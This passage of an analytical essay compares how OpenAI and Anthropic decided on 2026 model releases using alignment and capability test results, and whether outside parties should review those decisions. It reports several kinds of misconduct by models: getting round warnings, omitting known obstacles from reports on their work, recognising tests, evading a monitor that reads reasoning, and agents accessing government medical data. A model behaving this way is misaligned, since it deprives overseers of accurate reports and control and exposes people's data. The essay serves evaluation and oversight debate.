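OpenAI soon released a cheaper model from the same generation, GPT-6.1 Sol. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra* reports that it tried to get round warnings in 23.5% of tests, compared with 64.4% for the previous Sol and 17.4% for "Astra". The last figure appears to belong to GPT-6 Astra rather than the withheld model, which the article also discusses. If so, OpenAI released a model that did worse on this test than its existing flagship.

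There are at least three possible explanations. OpenAI may compare each model mainly with its own predecessor, and by that standard GPT-6.1 Sol had improved and GPT-6.1 Astra had not. It may also accept more misconduct from a model that can do less damage, in line with the earlier formula $a \le H/(qD)$. Or GPT-6.1 Astra may have done so badly on scope and honesty that it would have failed under any rule. Without GPT-6.1 Astra's results, nobody outside OpenAI can tell which explanation is right.

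### What followed the withheld release

Jackson reports that OpenAI planned to build later versions on the same base model while it worked on the faults. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, nearly two months after the cancellation. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) adds that OpenAI had only recently resumed training its most capable systems.

The capability results were again strong. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost. GPT-6.2 Astra was also OpenAI's first public release to reach the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

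The alignment results were mixed. The system card, as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the model behaved much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading a monitor that read its reasoning. The model had also become easier to jailbreak, so OpenAI adjusted when the model refuses high-risk requests.

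Leaving an obstacle out of a report resembles one of the two faults that kept GPT-6.1 Astra from release. It may be much milder than GPT-6.1 Astra's fault, because an incomplete report is usually less serious than a false one, and it may be rarer. But the coding company's rules would require a written explanation for any increase in this behaviour over an earlier release, even if the rate were within the limit. Similar scores on the other alignment tests are also weaker evidence than before, because the new model recognises tests more often.

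Barez's warning about GPT-6.1 Astra applies to its successor too. He argues that training a model to do better on the tests that revealed a problem may not fix the cause, so developers need evidence that the improvement carries over to other situations. Testing the model on a sealed set of new situations would provide some of that evidence.

### Anthropic's separate findings

In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported its capability and alignment findings separately before combining them in an argument about risk. The capability finding was that Opus 5 wasn't more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, a model that Anthropic had already made generally available. The alignment finding was that Opus 5 showed no new concerning properties. Since Anthropic had rated the alignment risk from Fable 5 as very low, these findings supported a similar conclusion about Opus 5.

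Readers can check each step of this argument. The earlier rating wouldn't have carried over if Opus 5 had behaved worse than Fable 5, or if it had been more capable, because the same tendencies could then have done more damage. Any mistake in the original assessment of Fable 5 would also affect the conclusion about Opus 5.

"Not more capable overall" describes a kind of average, so a model could fit that description and still be better at hiding misconduct or breaking out of a test environment. According to the summary quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 5*, the new model matched Fable 5 on many tests and beat it on some. The comparison therefore has to hold for the skills that matter to each risk.

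According to thezvi, Opus 5 raised less concern about cyberattacks and biological threats, partly because Anthropic avoided relevant training. This reduces risk differently from a filter, since a jailbreak can't bring out a skill the model doesn't have. Opus 5 would have lost points for this precaution under a merged score that counted hacking as a useful ability, and Fable 5 might have looked like the better choice for general use.

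Anthropic's September 2026 release, its next, shows most clearly how safeguards can affect a release decision. Anthropic released one model in two configurations. Claude Fable 5.1 was for general use and had extra safeguards that blocked certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 had a different level of safeguards. The two configurations have the same underlying capabilities, but each needs its own safeguard tests.

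If a company gave the two products a single score based on completed tasks, Fable 5.1 would lose points for every dangerous request its safeguards blocked. The score would favour the product with fewer restrictions, even though the safeguards are part of what makes Fable 5.1 suitable for the public.

### Whether developers should judge their own models

In all of these cases, the company that built the model decided whether to release it. Jackson objects to this because developers lose money when they delay a release. OpenAI had to drop the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra just before its annual developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. Jackson also cites OpenAI's security failures and the several weeks it apparently took to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data. The researchers quoted by the Science Media Centre mostly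 welcomed the decision to withhold the model, but Barez wanted independent oversight, and Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield wanted governments to set enforceable rules.

Others would leave the decision with the companies. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to President Trump, thinks AI companies should manage any safety risks themselves. The best practical argument for this is that only the developer has the full results in time. OpenAI's own tests found the problems with GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before the planned launch. Apollo's three days with GPT-6 Astra were too few for a firm conclusion, and AISI was still running follow-up experiments when OpenAI published the system card.

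However, outside evaluators lacked time and information largely because developers control when evaluators get access. This is a good reason to let them start earlier, as the embedded evaluators at both companies now do to some extent. A government could also require developers to submit results before a release without running every test itself.

Having the results in time is not enough to prevent a bad release either. OpenAI had its testers' warnings before it released the GPT-4o update, but went ahead because other evidence looked favourable. An independent reviewer might have made the same mistake, with the same numbers and the same test missing. But a reviewer with no stake in the launch would have had less reason to discount the testers' concerns.

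Developers' decisions about releasing their own models would be easier to check if they published the limits before testing and the results afterwards, including results for withheld models. A misconduct rate reveals much less about how to build a model than its training methods do, though developers may still worry about helping competitors. If OpenAI had published how often GPT-6.1 Astra misreported its work, outsiders could compare that rate with GPT-6.2 Astra's and see whether the model had improved or OpenAI had lowered its standard.
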